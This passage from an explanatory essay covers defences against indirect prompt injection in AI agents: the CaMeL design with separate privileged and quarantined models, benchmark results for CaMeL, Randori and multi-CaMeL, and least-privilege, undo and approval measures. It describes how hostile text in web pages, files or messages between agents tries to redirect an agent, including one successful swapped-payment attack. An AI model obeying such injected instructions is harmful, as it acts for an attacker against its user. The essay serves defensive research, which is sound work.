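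A safe fallback is also harder to define outside physical control systems. Stopping is often the right choice for an agent, but if it has moved half of a company's records to a new database, stopping may leave both databases unusable. Somebody has to work out beforehand where the job can safely stop.

### Accidents and attacks

Error rates measured in normal use are a poor guide to what an attacker can do. If a model makes a dangerous mistake on one input in a thousand, an attacker who finds such an input can send it repeatedly.

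Network designers faced the same problem with checksums, which detect accidental damage but not deliberate changes. Computing TCP's checksum requires no secret, so anyone who alters a packet in transit can replace the checksum with one that matches. To detect tampering, networks use cryptography. In one common method, which TLS uses to protect web pages, the sender computes a short code from the data and a secret key shared with the receiver. Someone without the key can change the data but has practically no chance of producing the matching code.

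Cryptographic checks can show that a page came from the right website and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that a model can safely follow what it says. A genuine shopping site may carry a stranger's review that contains hostile instructions meant for AI agents, and an agent can receive them even when every check passes. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection.

Routers are less exposed to this problem because a packet keeps its control information in a header, separate from its contents. The text of an email doesn't change where routers send the packets that carry it. A language model receives the user's instructions and the text of a web page as one stream of words, with no firm boundary between them.

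Developers can train models to ignore instructions in untrusted text, or filter the text first. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) points out that these defences generally depend on a model behaving as it was trained to, and so give no firm guarantee. Like other verifiers, a filter sometimes accepts text it should reject, and attackers search for such text. Developers can instead assume that some hostile text will get through and limit the harm it can cause.

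### How CaMeL keeps data from giving orders

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), restores some of the separation that packets have. It builds on an earlier proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to use two models, one that can act and one that reads untrusted text. If a user asks an agent to find some meeting notes and send a summary to a colleague, CaMeL works as follows:

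1. A privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program that finds the notes, has them summarised and sends the summary to the colleague.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the notes without showing them to the privileged model.
3. A quarantined model reads the notes and writes the summary. It has no tools, so it cannot send anything.
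4. The interpreter records where each piece of data came from, and carries that record over to anything derived from it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the data against a security policy. A policy may, for example, forbid sending private data to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

If the notes contain a hidden instruction to email a stranger, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it can only write a strange summary. It can't add an email to the program, because the privileged model finished writing the program before the quarantined model read the notes.

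CaMeL doesn't need to detect the attack, just as the car's monitor doesn't need to detect that the network has taken a wrong turn. For the same reason, CaMeL doesn't ensure that the summary is correct. Untrusted text can still put false statements in the summary and influence which of the program's existing branches the interpreter follows.

### The cost in completed tasks

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, from 2025, reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in a standard test called AgentDojo while completing a comparable number of tasks. Later results are less favourable when the security policies are switched on. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, and compared it with their own system, Randori. With GPT-5.2 as the model, the results were:

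| System | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policy checks | 66.7% | 239 of 240 |
| CaMeL with policy checks | 37.5% | 231 of 231 |
| Randori, checks always on | 75% | 430 of 432 |

The table omits the attacked CaMeL runs that did not finish. With only 16 tasks, the completion rates are uncertain by about 20 percentage points or more, so Randori's lead over CaMeL without checks may be due to chance. Switching on CaMeL's checks lowered the completion rate by more than that lead, and the drop was similar with a second model, from 70.8% to 37.5%.

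The policy checks added little measured security here because separating the two models had already stopped most attacks. In about two-thirds of the task and attack combinations, the attack needed a step that a program for the user's task would never contain. For example, if the user wants a summary of recent transactions, the program has no step that sends money. The checks matter more when the task involves the kind of action the attacker wants.

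One such task is paying a bill as instructed in a text file. The file is untrusted, but the payment details have to come from it, so a rule against using untrusted data for payments also blocks the task. Randori lets the planning model mark data as trusted before reading any of it. Without this option, one model's completed runs fell from 36 of 48 to 30, and another's from 31 to 26.

In both successful attacks on Randori, the user had told the agent to follow a file, but the attacker had replaced it with a different payment request, which the agent paid. Garby and colleagues believe data tracking cannot prevent this, because the agent was following the user's instruction. Only someone who knows what the bill should say could have noticed the change.

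The tracking software can also contain mistakes. Garby and colleagues found cases where CaMeL's interpreter failed to mark data as secret or untrusted when it should have. They wrote Randori in a language whose data-tracking rules they had proved sound using the proof checker Lean. The proof covers how data moves, but a developer still has to label the sources correctly and put checks on the right tools.

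### Passing work between protected agents

CaMeL was designed for a single agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues show that its protection can fail when several agents work together. One agent may treat a web page as untrusted but include some of its text in a message to a second agent. The second agent then trusts the whole message, including the web page's text, as instructions from its user. As with the gateway at M.I.T., the check on each link passes, but the damage happens between links.

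Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately, so the second agent's privileged model never sees the untrusted text. They tested five models on 949 attacked tasks each. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. Without protection, the success rate was 36.1% for GPT-4.1 and zero for GPT-5.5.

Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the zeros do not show immunity. The benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, and attackers who adapt to their target have had some success against every leading model they have been tested on. The stronger evidence for multi-CaMeL is that it closes the route every remaining attack had used.

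Both versions completed fewer ordinary tasks than unprotected agents, though the loss was smaller for the strongest models. Most of the failures came from having to write the plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that finds something unexpected can add a step, but a CaMeL agent can only follow paths already in its program. In some runs, one agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead. The program carried on with that data and produced a wrong answer, even though no attacker was involved and no security rule was broken.

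### Permissions, undo and approval

Engineers can also limit harm without a special architecture. The most basic method is to give an agent only the permissions its task requires. An agent that can read a calendar but not send messages can't email the calendar to anyone. An agent that pays from a separate account holding $500, with no overdraft or linked card, can lose at most $500, whether the cause is a misunderstanding, a duplicate payment or an attack.

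Broad permissions often allow too much. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if an agent is allowed to send email at all, hostile text may get it to send sensitive data in a plausible message. Finer rules, such as a list of approved recipients, reduce this risk but take work to write and maintain. Restrictions also block some legitimate work. When a supplier changes its email address, the agent can't write to the new one until somebody updates the list.

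An agent can have more freedom when its mistakes can be undone. A harness can keep old versions of files, move deleted records to a holding area, or delay each email by ten minutes. This takes storage and adds delay, and restoring an old version may also discard good work done since. Undo also depends on somebody noticing the mistake in time. If the system keeps old versions for 30 days and an accountant finds the error at the end of the quarter, the original may be gone. Some actions can't be undone. Nobody can make a recipient forget a confidential email, and a bank may be unable to recover a payment once the money has moved on.

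For actions like these, the harness can wait for a person's approval. Garby and colleagues cite another secure system, TypeGuard, which completed 15 of 21 workplace messaging tasks without its policies and 8 with them. TypeGuard's developers suggest asking the user to confirm actions that the policies would otherwise block. Confirmation could recover some of the lost tasks, since the user may know that an unusual payment is legitimate.

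Approving an agent's actions takes a person's time and attention. If the agent takes 200 actions a day and each approval takes 30 seconds, approving all of them takes an hour and 40 minutes. If only ten are irreversible, approving just those takes five minutes, and the person is more likely to read them carefully.

The harness should show the person approving an action the actual recipient, amount and attachments, taken from the request it is about to send. If the model writes the description instead, the approval depends on the component it is meant to guard against. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which proposes an approval gate for changes that AI agents make to cloud infrastructure, says that software can guarantee that no change takes effect without approval, but that whether an approved change is a good one remains a matter of probability.
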